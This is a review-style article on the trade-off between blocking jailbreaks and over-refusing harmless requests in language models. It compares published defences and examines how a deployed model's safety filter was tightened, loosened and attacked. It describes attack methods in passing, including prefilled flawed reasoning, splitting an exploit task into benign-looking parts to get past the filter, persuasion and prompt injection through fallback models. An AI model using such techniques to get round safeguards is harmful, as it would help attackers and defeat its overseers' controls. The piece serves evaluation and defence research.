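Attack success almost disappeared, but over-refusal rose on four of the five models. The paper's headline figure of 88.5% compliance with harmless requests obscures much of this increase because it averages XSTest with ordinary requests that the models nearly always answer. The XSTest result may also be too favorable, since the training data included the other 200 harmless XSTest questions.

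In the threshold model, the averages correspond to a rise in discrimination from about 2.0 to 3.0 and a fall in the threshold from 1.4 to 0.8. The method therefore made the models better at telling attacks from harmless requests, but also more inclined to refuse. One reason for this inclination may be that Coalson and Hong chose each model's final version by its results on 50 harmful prompts, which favours versions that refuse more.

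Much of the extra over-refusal seems avoidable. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights for Qwen, but trained the whole model for the others, and Qwen was the only model that refused fewer XSTest questions afterwards. When they trained Gemma 2 9B the way they had trained Qwen, its average compliance with harmless requests rose from 86.1% to 94.4%, which implies it refused at most about 11% of the XSTest questions instead of 24%. The success rates of four of the attacks changed by no more than about 0.6 points.

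Giving harmless requests more weight in training made Gemma 2 2B comply with far more of them, with only a small rise in attack success. Raising the weight from 0 to 2 increased average compliance with harmless requests from 40.8% to 94.5% and attack success from 0.1% to 1.8%.

Another test supports the idea behind the method. When the researchers removed only the latest direction in each round, attacks succeeded about five times as often as with the full method, while compliance on harmless requests was similar. On Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions from the model trained this simpler way raised harmful compliance from 0% to 97%, compared with 1% for the full method. The model trained with the full method had learned to refuse without relying on any of the ten directions.

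### RECAP: recovering from a bad start

Reasoning models tend to continue in whatever direction their thinking starts. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* by giving models the first 200 words of another model's reasoning. When those words came from a less safe model, a 32-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers fell from 72% to 35%.

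Their method, RECAP, trains models to recover from such a start. For half of the safety-related training prompts, the researchers insert up to 500 words of flawed reasoning, which leans towards helping on harmful prompts and towards refusing on harmless ones. The model then continues the reasoning and answers. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model that follows the inserted text gets little reward. The model is trained only on the words it writes itself, so it doesn't learn to produce the flawed text.

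Peng and colleagues tested two models that DeepSeek had trained to reason, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. As a control, they also trained each model with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts and rewards, without the inserted reasoning. The table shows 100 minus the paper's safety and helpfulness scores, so lower is better throughout. WildJailbreak is a public set of manipulated harmful requests.

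| Model and training | WildJailbreak attacks | FORTRESS attacks | XSTest, not helped | FORTRESS harmless prompts, not helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 75.6 | 39.2 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama 8B, ordinary training | 27.1 | 31.1 | 22.0 | 17.2 |
| Llama 8B, RECAP | 11.3 | 13.2 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 14B, original | 65.6 | 42.1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 14B, ordinary training | 22.4 | 32.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
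| Qwen 14B, RECAP | 8.4 | 19.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

On Llama, ordinary training made the model safer but more than doubled over-refusal on XSTest. RECAP made it safer still and brought over-refusal back to about the original level. Discrimination, measured with WildJailbreak and XSTest, was about 0.6 for the original model, 1.4 after ordinary training and 2.6 after RECAP. On Qwen, ordinary training didn't raise over-refusal, so RECAP had little to reduce.

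For the reward in the main experiment, another model graded how safe each answer was on a continuous scale. With a simple safe-or-unsafe label instead, the RECAP version of Llama failed to help with only 4.8% of XSTest questions, but 17.9% of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded. Discrimination was again about 2.6. RECAP thus gave the model a better tradeoff curve between answering harmless questions and resisting attacks, and the form of the reward determined where on that curve the model ended up.

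Peng and colleagues also designed attacks against RECAP. One replaced all of the model's reasoning, which an attacker can do with open-weight models and some commercial services. Unsafe answers stayed below 4% with RECAP, compared with 27% to 30% after ordinary training. Repeatedly telling the model to start again from the same flawed reasoning had little effect.

RECAP did less well against unfamiliar attacks on the prompt. Harmful requests disguised as programming tasks succeeded 15% to 21% of the time against the Llama version, compared with 37% to 48% after ordinary training. The researchers report only safety scores for these attacks, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing requests in this format whether or not they are harmful.

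### LLM-VA: linking the judgement of harm to the decision to answer

In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited a model's weights directly instead of training it further. At each layer, they used simple classifiers to find two directions. One separates requests the model answers from those it refuses, and the other separates harmless requests from harmful ones. The two directions were nearly at right angles in all 12 models they studied.

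The researchers conclude that judging harm and deciding whether to answer are independent processes in models, which is too strong, because the original Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of one set of plainly harmful prompts and only 17% of XSTest's harmless ones. But a weak link between the two could explain why a model sometimes answers a request that it internally represents as harmful. It also suggests why simply strengthening or weakening the answer direction creates a trade-off, because this makes a model more or less likely to answer everything, as moving the threshold does.

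LLM-VA instead makes the activity that leads to an answer follow the activity that indicates harmlessness. Suppose a layer turns an input x into an output xW, where W is a matrix of weights. If a is the answer direction and b is the harmless direction, the method looks for a change Δ such that, for every input,

x(W + Δ)a = (σₐ/σ_b) xWb

The two σ terms are the usual spread of activity along each direction, so their ratio puts both on the same scale. The smallest change that works is

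Δ = ((σₐ/σ_b)Wb − Wa)aᵀ

Changing one layer affects the later ones, so the researchers repeat the process up to 30 times and keep the version that does best on a separate set of prompts.

On average, attack success fell by 18.5 percentage points and over-refusal by 22 points. But the researchers deliberately chose cases that the original models got wrong, which left more room for improvement than usual. They also tested each model on only 50 prompts from each of four sets, and ran the experiment once.

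The results on unfamiliar test sets were much weaker. On OR-Bench, average over-refusal fell from 45.3% to 41.9% and compliance with plain toxic prompts fell from 7.6% to 6.1%. For 10 of the 12 models, one rate rose as the other fell.

| Model | OR-Bench over-refusal, before | OR-Bench over-refusal, after | Toxic prompts answered, before | Toxic prompts answered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.3% | 37.3% | 48.7% | 17.3% |
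| Phi-4 4B | 58.8% | 18.7% | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Phi-4 15B | 72.7% | 53.4% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.3% | 51.9% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

These changes involved different trade-offs. Mistral's discrimination fell slightly, from about 1.5 to 1.3, so the edit mostly made it refuse more. The smaller Phi-4 model's discrimination rose from about 1.8 to 2.3, so it gained much more on harmless requests than it lost on harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B's over-refusal on XSTest fell by 10 points, but its compliance with harmful prompts rose from 0.6% to 7.7% on one set and from 0% to 4.0% on another.

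Zhang and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat the edit, and they warn that it could create a new weakness. If the decision to answer depends more closely on the model's judgement of harm, anyone who can cause the model to misjudge a harmful request may get an answer. A convincing false context could be a particular problem because it makes the request look legitimate. LLM-VA should help more against the attacks in *HARC* that suppress refusal but leave the model's internal signal of harm intact.

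### Methods applied while the model runs

Other defences inspect or adjust the model as it answers instead of changing its weights. A developer can add them without retraining, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out.

*Beyond the Prompt* describes ReFuse, a defence for diffusion language models, which start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in many positions at once. Before the model writes anything, one detector scores its internal activity for the prompt for harm, and another scores the activity at the blank positions. ReFuse takes a weighted average of the two scores and refuses if the result reaches a set threshold. The table gives results for the model LLaDA-8B.

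| Defence | Average attack success | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 12.2% |
| RPO | 43.5% | 28.3% |
| Self-Reminder | 28.4% | 20.6% |
| Prompt detector only | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Refuse if either detector reacts | 3.7% | 20.0% |
| ReFuse | 3.3% | 15.6% |

RPO and Self-Reminder, which add safety text to the prompt, caused more over-refusal than ReFuse and were much less effective. The prompt detector alone gave most of the protection without increasing over-refusal. Using both detectors stopped more attacks, and averaging their scores caused fewer wrong refusals than refusing whenever either one triggered.

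ReFuse was less successful on another diffusion model, Dream-7B. Average attack success fell from 44.3% to 13.2%, but attacks that hid a harmful request inside an innocent-looking task still succeeded 87% of the time. Over-refusal rose by 5 points.

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports reductions in both attack success and over-refusal. Its method compares how widely the model spreads its attention while writing with how widely it did while reading the prompt. If the spread stays unusually wide, TERM weakens or reverses the changes made by one layer. Across three main models and seven attacks, average attack success fell from 63.4% to 5.1% and over-refusal from 8.1% to 2.9%. Both averages were lower than those of seven other run-time defences.

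Results were less consistent on nine other models, where over-refusal rose on four. On Qwen3 14B, for example, it rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. Without the comparison with the prompt, TERM still stopped 94% of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B but refused 78% of harmless requests. Dang and colleagues leave testing against attacks designed to defeat TERM to future work.

### Reducing over-refusal after training

Most of these methods try to stop attacks and then check for over-refusal. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make four Llama models refuse fewer harmless prompts. For this they built XSB, which has 340 harmless prompts that look harmful and 240 unsafe ones.

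They first used a standard method to estimate which words in a prompt caused a refusal. They then told the model to ignore those words, had a language model rephrase the prompt, or reduced the model's attention to those words. The table averages the results over the four models.

| Method | Harmless prompts not answered | Unsafe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 50.3% |
| Ignore the words | 7.0% | 52.6% |
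| Rephrase the prompt | 2.3% | 53.3% |
| Reduce attention to the words | 4.3% | 61.0% |

Every method increased compliance with both harmless and unsafe prompts on every model, but the size of the trade-off varied a lot. Rephrasing removed about three quarters of the over-refusal and raised unsafe compliance by 3 points. Reducing attention removed less over-refusal and raised unsafe compliance by nearly 11 points. In the threshold model, rephrasing improved discrimination from about 1.3 to 1.9, while reducing attention mostly raised the threshold.

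XSB contains no manipulated requests, so the study doesn't show whether these changes made the models easier to manipulate. Rephrasing is somewhat concerning because it removes alarming words while keeping the meaning, and Karne used much the same kind of rewording to get harmful requests past Gemma. An automatic rephraser could therefore do some of the rewording for an attacker, although Karne also allowed pretexts and several attempts.

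### Which improvements are larger than chance?

Chang and colleagues' models show roughly how much attack success can vary when nothing meaningful has changed. When one model's average failure rate was used to estimate the average for its pretraining data, the standard error was 3.44 percentage points. A little over a third of that variance came from the later training, where only the order of the examples differed. This implies a standard deviation of about 2 points between versions trained from the same pretraining run.

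By that estimate, chance could account for a difference of about 4 points between a newly trained version and a fixed original, or about 6 points between two newly trained versions. These figures come from very small models and are based on counting every answer that isn't a refusal. We also expect less variation when attack success is close to zero. Even so, they are a good reason to be cautious about small improvements from one training run.

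The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over the main models in each study. The rates come from different tests, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Method | Change in over-refusal | Change in attack success | Persuasion tested separately? | Did attackers adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed alignment | +12.8 | −26.8 | Yes | Yes, in three of six attacks |
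| RECAP, compared with the original | −1.1 | −60.8 | No | Yes, by rewriting its reasoning |
| RECAP, compared with ordinary training | −6.9 | −15.0 | No | Yes, by rewriting its reasoning |
| LLM-VA, chosen hard cases | −22.0 | −18.5 | No | No |
| LLM-VA, OR-Bench | −3.3 | −1.5 (plain requests) | No | No |
| ReFuse, LLaDA-8B | +3.3 | −60.0 | No | Not reported |
| TERM | −5.2 | −58.3 | No | No |
| XSB, rephrasing | −7.5 | +3.1 (plain requests) | No | No attacks tested |
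| XSB, reduced attention | −5.5 | +10.8 (plain requests) | No | No attacks tested |

The large reductions in attack success are well beyond this range. RECAP's advantage over ordinary training is also well beyond it, especially since Peng and colleagues averaged three runs of each. Fail-closed alignment's lead of 0.4 points over the best competing defence is far too small to show that it is better. LLM-VA's average change on harmful OR-Bench prompts is also small and depends on the result for Mistral. Without that model, compliance with those prompts rose by 1.2 points while over-refusal fell by 6.4.

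Chang and colleagues' estimate covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how much over-refusal varies by chance. The number of test questions gives a partial indication. RECAP's 1.5-point improvement over the original Llama on XSTest is only about four questions out of 250, so the safer conclusion is that RECAP didn't increase over-refusal. ReFuse's 3.3-point increase on LLaDA-8B is about six questions out of 180. On Llama, the fall from 22% with ordinary training to 8% with RECAP is much harder to explain by chance.

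There is little evidence on persuasion. Only Coalson and Hong report results for persuasion attacks separately, and those attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before the defence. The reduction to 0.2% appeared in all five models, but it is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against persuasion that works half the time, as in Meincke and colleagues' experiments. None of the studies tested the same false claim on matched harmful and harmless requests, so a model that resisted the attacks might also have learned to disregard honest users who explain why they are asking.

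## Claude Fable 5: tightening and loosening a deployed filter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a commercial model with a separate filter for dangerous requests, in June 2026. It made the filter stricter in July and looser in August without changing the model. This allowed a direct comparison between versions of the filter, similar to the comparisons researchers make when they change one part of an open-weight model's training. Anthropic reports that the August change removed most of the blocks on biology questions, but its announcement includes no measurement of whether the new filter is easier to get past.

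### How the filter works

Fable 5's filter is a set of safety classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 describes two stages for cybersecurity. First, a detector monitors the model's internal activity in every exchange and flags exchanges that appear related to cybersecurity. A language model then checks the flagged exchanges, and the system combines the results from both stages to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained this second model on harmful exchanges, including versions altered to resemble attacks. SC World describes the same two stages in the original Fable 5.

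Fable 5's refusals come from its training, whereas blocks come from the filter, so Anthropic can change how much the filter blocks without retraining the model. When the filter blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to a weaker model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, which may well answer it. The refusal rates in Anthropic's system cards come from tests without this filter, so they can be close to zero while users still run into many blocks.

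### A strict launch and a stricter return

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards and is offered to a small group of vetted organisations. In the launch announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's filter was stricter than ideal and would send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback to Opus 4.8.

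That figure is a poor guide for people who work in the filtered subjects, because most sessions don't involve those subjects. If 4% of sessions concerned biology or cybersecurity and the filter interrupted every one, 96% would still have no fallback. *Artificial Analysis* saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. According to CSO, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that the system rerouted even routine work on responding to break-ins.

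Anthropic withdrew both models three days after launch. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government then barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

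The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cyber classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The 99% figure doesn't measure resistance in general, because Anthropic trained the classifier to stop this particular technique.

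Anthropic explains the filter's strictness as a safety margin, meaning that it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. In the threshold model, a wider margin means a lower threshold. An attack that makes requests look slightly less suspicious then gets only the requests in the margin past the filter, because clearly harmful ones still score above the threshold. Anthropic considers the attacks on Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be of this minor kind.

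### Fewer blocks from August to November

On August 7, Anthropic loosened the biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples based on those rules. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now reach Fable 5 far more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by August was Claude Opus 5.

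Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its programming tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber filter. The comparison is with Fable 5's previous safeguards, which may mean the stricter ones from July. If, for example, the July change had raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60% cut would leave 60, only 40% below the launch level. The system card confirms that false positives are lower than at launch. But it also reports that the filter triggers more often than the one on Opus 5, and that Anthropic chose a wide safety margin because the new model is more capable at cybersecurity.

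The latest version, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable and an application process for Mythos.

### A better classifier or a narrower definition?

A filter can block fewer requests because it recognises harm better, because its threshold is looser, or because its developer has decided to allow more. Anthropic partly did the last of these for Fable 5.1. In July, it had sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories.

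| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, responding to break-ins | Allow, apart from mistakes |

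Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but not in compiled programs, where Anthropic thinks the work more often helps attackers. Anthropic says this change accounts for part of the 60% reduction in interventions, but doesn't say how much. Suppose the old filter made 100 interventions, of which 50 were for debugging, 30 for finding vulnerabilities in source code and 20 for writing exploits. Allowing searches for vulnerabilities in source code removes 30 interventions even if the classifier is no better at recognising harm. The new filter would then need to remove only 30 of the 50 mistaken debugging interventions to reach 60%.

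A narrower definition also changes what counts as manipulation. Amazon's researchers needed a special technique to make Fable 5 find vulnerabilities, but a user of Fable 5.1 can just ask it to search source code for them. A test that follows the current policy wouldn't count such a request as a successful attack, so the measured attack success rate could fall while more people get the same help.

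Some evidence suggests that the classifier improved too. In a sample of real cybersecurity sessions that a language model had judged purely defensive, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's. Most such work already counted as benign, so the new definition probably explains little of the drop. A looser threshold could explain it, but the new filter also got the maximum score on a test of how many harmful examples it flags.

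But a test like that can miss a much looser threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the biology filter at launch blocked half of all harmless biology requests and had a discrimination of 4. An 85% cut leaves 7.5% of harmless requests blocked, and the table shows two ways to achieve it. The last column assumes that manipulation lowers the suspicion scores of harmful requests by two units.

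| Filter | Threshold t | Discrimination d | Harmless requests blocked | Plain harmful requests missed | Manipulated harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 0 | 4 | 50% | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Looser threshold | 1.44 | 4 | 7.5% | 0.5% | 28.8% |
| Better classifier | 1.44 | 5.44 | 7.5% | 0.003% | 2.3% |

The looser threshold misses about one in 200 plain harmful requests, which a small test could easily overlook, but it misses more than a quarter under attack. Anthropic checked that the retrained biology classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use requests, but unless that check included manipulated requests, it might not distinguish between these two filters. Anthropic says the classifier draws finer distinctions, and its diagram also shows a smaller safety margin, so the change was probably a mixture of the two.

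It is also unclear what fell by 85%. In August, Anthropic applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, which would include correct blocks. In September, it applied the figure to fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which are all false positives.

### How the filter held up against attackers

Before the launch, over 1,000 hours of testing in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, which is Anthropic's term for any method that lets a user work with a model as if it had no safeguards. The British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Another tester sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, plainly and with 30 publicly known attack techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none.

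*Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) claimed that someone had already bypassed the model's cyber restrictions. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that examples posted by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator didn't prove a real bypass of its core safeguards. Individual examples can show that a weakness exists, but they don't measure how often an attack works.

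The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the July filter change. Anthropic reports that the centre found them extraordinarily strong, but gives no numbers. The same month, the non-profit FAR.AI published its AI Security Leaderboard. Its testers did not break Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but they broke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Cost is a useful measure because Anthropic doubts that any model can be fully immune and says it aims to make attacks slow and expensive. But the leaderboard compares different companies' systems, and it was published before the August change.

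The September tests come closest to a before-and-after comparison. Anthropic had a language model without safeguards attack several Claude models, with up to 400 calls per session. The attacker could detect when the filter blocked it, then go back and try something else. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 on the same tasks. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions on Fable 5.1 and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

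Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to produce working exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities. It never succeeded with Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into parts that each looked defensive or educational, and in four of those sessions they obtained an exploit with help from a less capable model. The filter blocked requests that stated the real goal. Anthropic's policy allowed every part that Fable 5.1 supplied, so judging each request more strictly would also have blocked honest programmers. Anthropic expects weaker models could have produced similar results on their own.

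These tests showed no sign that Fable 5.1's looser cyber filter is easier to manipulate. However, the model changed along with the filter, and improvements in the model could mask a weaker filter. There is even less evidence on biology, where only the filter changed.

Anthropic could settle the biology question by testing Fable 5 with both the launch filter and the August filter, using the same harmless, plain harmful and manipulated requests and the same definition of harm. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker already has a suitable set of attacks. Its biological benchmark covers 54 models, and Gray Swan keeps the prompts private so that developers can't train on them. Recent single-attempt failure rates include 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol. But Gray Swan publishes one report per model, and the August update changed Fable 5's filter without creating a new model.

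Anthropic does report both kinds of error for a different safeguard. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Fable 5 assessed each conversation for misuse after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. In the threshold model, the 78% figure implies a discrimination of about 3.1. Because the reference labels come from another classifier, mistakes that both make would not show up. Still, detection and false-positive rates for the old and new biology filters would be far more informative than the 85% figure.

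### When the weaker model answers

Counting blocked attacks as failures can make the system look safer than it is, because the weaker model may still help. Let f be the share of manipulated harmful requests that the filter catches. If the main model helps with a share a of the requests it receives, and the weaker model with a share b, then

attack success = (1 − f)a + fb

If f is 90%, a is 5% and b is 10%, the filter raises the attack success rate from 5% to 9.5%, but it cuts the share of attacks that get harmful help from the stronger model from 5% to 0.5%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much more dangerous the stronger model's help would be.

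Something similar happened in tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads while working. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), by the blogger paddo, collects the results from the Fable 5.1 system card. In one coding test, the filter sent 64% of requests to a weaker model, and every successful attack came from those requests. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 responses that Fable 5.1 wrote itself. In a test of computer use, 21 of 29 successful attacks involved a fallback model. These attacks target an honest user's AI system, so they aren't direct evidence about users who lie or plead. But Anthropic found that the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

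Replacing Opus 4.8 with a more robust fallback model could therefore improve resistance without changing how many requests the filter blocks. It could also give honest users better answers when the filter blocks their requests by mistake, though a more capable fallback could also help attackers more.

### The cost to ordinary work

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so comparing their scores shows how much the filter lowers performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a gap equivalent to three or four tasks. The subjects include physics simulation, formal proofs and speeding up graphics chips, and paddo points out that none of the tasks is about cybersecurity. When the cyber filter triggered anyway, Opus 4.8 took over and did worse.

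Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the 5.1-point gap could partly be chance. But paddo quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to the tasks where the filter intervened. Anthropic adds in the footnote that an earlier, less precise version of the cyber filter was running, so the gap may be smaller with the version that customers received.

A fallback can also have worse effects than a somewhat weaker answer. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped partway through harmless work. Security professionals can apply for verified access to Claude models with looser cyber filters, but this is little help to a physicist or programmer who has no reason to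 expect a block.

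## What developers report about their own models

Anthropic's 85% figure for Fable 5's biology filter measures only one side of the trade-off. The company's system cards report both kinds of error for the models without the filter. Both error rates are usually low, but the cards show several trade-offs between them, most clearly when Claude Sonnet 4.6 is compared with Claude Sonnet 5.

### Anthropic's figures from Opus 4 to Fable 5.1

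Anthropic's standard test in 2026 uses single harmful and harmless messages on the same 16 policy areas, in seven languages. A response to a harmful message counts as safe if it doesn't help with the harm. The company also tests longer conversations, in which another Claude model plays the user. Anthropic's experts specify the user's persona, aims and tactics. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout.

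The table covers models run without a system prompt. The 2025 figures come from Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* and from *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on a later card. The June 2026 figures come from Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5, and the September figures come from its card for Fable 5.1. The last two columns give the share of conversations each model handled appropriately.

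| Test date | Model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Over-refusal | Child safety conversations | Self-harm conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Opus 4 | 97.27% | | | |
| 2025 | Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 0.13% | | |
| 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | | 0.05% | | |
| 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 0.23% | | |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 0.40% | 92% | 74% |
| June 2026 | Mythos Preview | 95.86% | 0.01% | 85% | 70% |
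| June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 0.35% | 89% | 61% |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | 89% | 54% |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 0.59% | 88% | 63% |
| September 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 88% | 63% |
| September 2026 | Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 86% | 69% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 84% | 60% |

The 2025 and 2026 figures aren't comparable. The share of safe responses fell from 99.78% for Opus 4.5 to about 97% for most of the 2026 models, possibly because the prompts were harder, the models were worse, or both. No model in the table appears in both years, so we can't tell which.

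The June and September figures are easier to compare because Sonnet 5's results barely changed between them. However, Anthropic changed some of its other conversation tests. It substantially revised the tracking and surveillance test for the Sonnet 5 card and introduced a new influence operations test for Fable 5.1, which counts even partial help as harmful.

A model's score can also change between cards for other reasons. Fable 5's safe-response rate on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, was 98.51% in the June card and 99.54% in the September one. Sonnet 5's rate on the same site stayed at 99.20%, so new test prompts probably don't explain the difference. Anthropic may have changed Fable 5's system prompt. Fable 5's increase of about one percentage point is larger than the gap between many pairs of models.

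### The ceiling problem

By late 2025, models had almost no room left to improve on the harmful half of the test, which the commentary on Opus 4.5 describes as saturated. The commentary treats over-refusal as the real test, but over-refusal rates were also close to zero. It calls the rise from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 to 0.23% for Opus 4.5 important, although this amounts to fewer than two extra refusals per 1,000 harmless prompts.

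A looser threshold may add very few failures on plain harmful requests but many on manipulated ones, as in the invented example of Fable 5's biology filter. When both error rates are this low, loosening the threshold can therefore seem to have almost no downside.

A low over-refusal rate may also just mean that the harmless prompts are easy. Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.40% of Anthropic's harmless prompts. It refused the benign biology prompts in *RefusalBench* about 100 times as often, though that set is small and a safety classifier may have caused some of the refusals.

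Models' scores vary more on Anthropic's conversation tests than on its single-message tests. Success rates in conversations about self-harm ranged from 54% to 74%, while the same models all responded safely to more than 94% of single harmful messages. But the margins of error are wide, at 14 points for Mythos 5 and 9 points for Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that each model was tested on only about 50 to 100 conversations. The tests also measure only one side of the trade-off, because they don't include matching conversations with an honest user whom the model should help.

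### The same models with a system prompt

Plain tests can still detect a small trade-off when only a model's instructions change. Anthropic tests its models both without a system prompt and with the one it uses on claude.ai, which includes safety instructions.

| Model | Unsafe responses, no system prompt | Unsafe responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
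| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.29% | 1.71% | 0.40% | 0.99% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 1.21% | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |

The system prompt reduced unsafe responses and increased over-refusal in all five models. In the threshold model, it lowered the threshold of four models by about 0.15 to 0.5. Their discrimination changed by no more than about 0.2, rising slightly for two and falling slightly for two. We can't calculate these values for the fifth model, Fable 5.1, because it refused no harmless prompts without the system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth also found that system prompts mostly move the threshold.

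The trade-off varied a lot between models. Assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the prompt removed about one unsafe response for each wrong refusal it added with Sonnet 4.6, and about 14 with Fable 5.1. The prompt also raised Fable 5.1's success rate in claude.ai conversations about self-harm from 60% to 94%. A developer who builds a product on Fable 5.1 without similar instructions would get neither improvement.

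### Sonnet 5 and malicious coding requests

Anthropic tests Claude Code separately, using 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 permitted ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each request ten times, with Claude Code's usual system prompt but without safety classifiers. In the table, over-refusal is the share of permitted requests that the model didn't successfully help with.

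| Model | Malicious requests refused | Over-refusal | Threshold t | Discrimination d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60% | 2.67% | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 8.45% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Mythos Preview | 96.21% | 10.84% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 5.16% | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 0.36% | 2.7 | 4.0 |

Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused harmless requests more than three times as often. Anthropic calls this increase slight, which is fair in percentage points but less fair for a security worker who depends on the tool.

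Most of the change seems to come from a lower threshold for refusing. If Sonnet 4.6 had kept its own ability to tell malicious requests from harmless ones but adopted Sonnet 5's threshold, it would have complied with about 10% of the malicious requests instead of 23%. Sonnet 5 complied with about 8%. The remaining gap of roughly 2 points is only one or two of the 61 requests, so it is weak evidence that Sonnet 5 is better at telling them apart.

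The rise in over-refusal is also uncertain, since it amounts to only three or four requests. Repeating each request ten times shows how consistently a model answers it, but doesn't make the 61 requests more representative of real security work.

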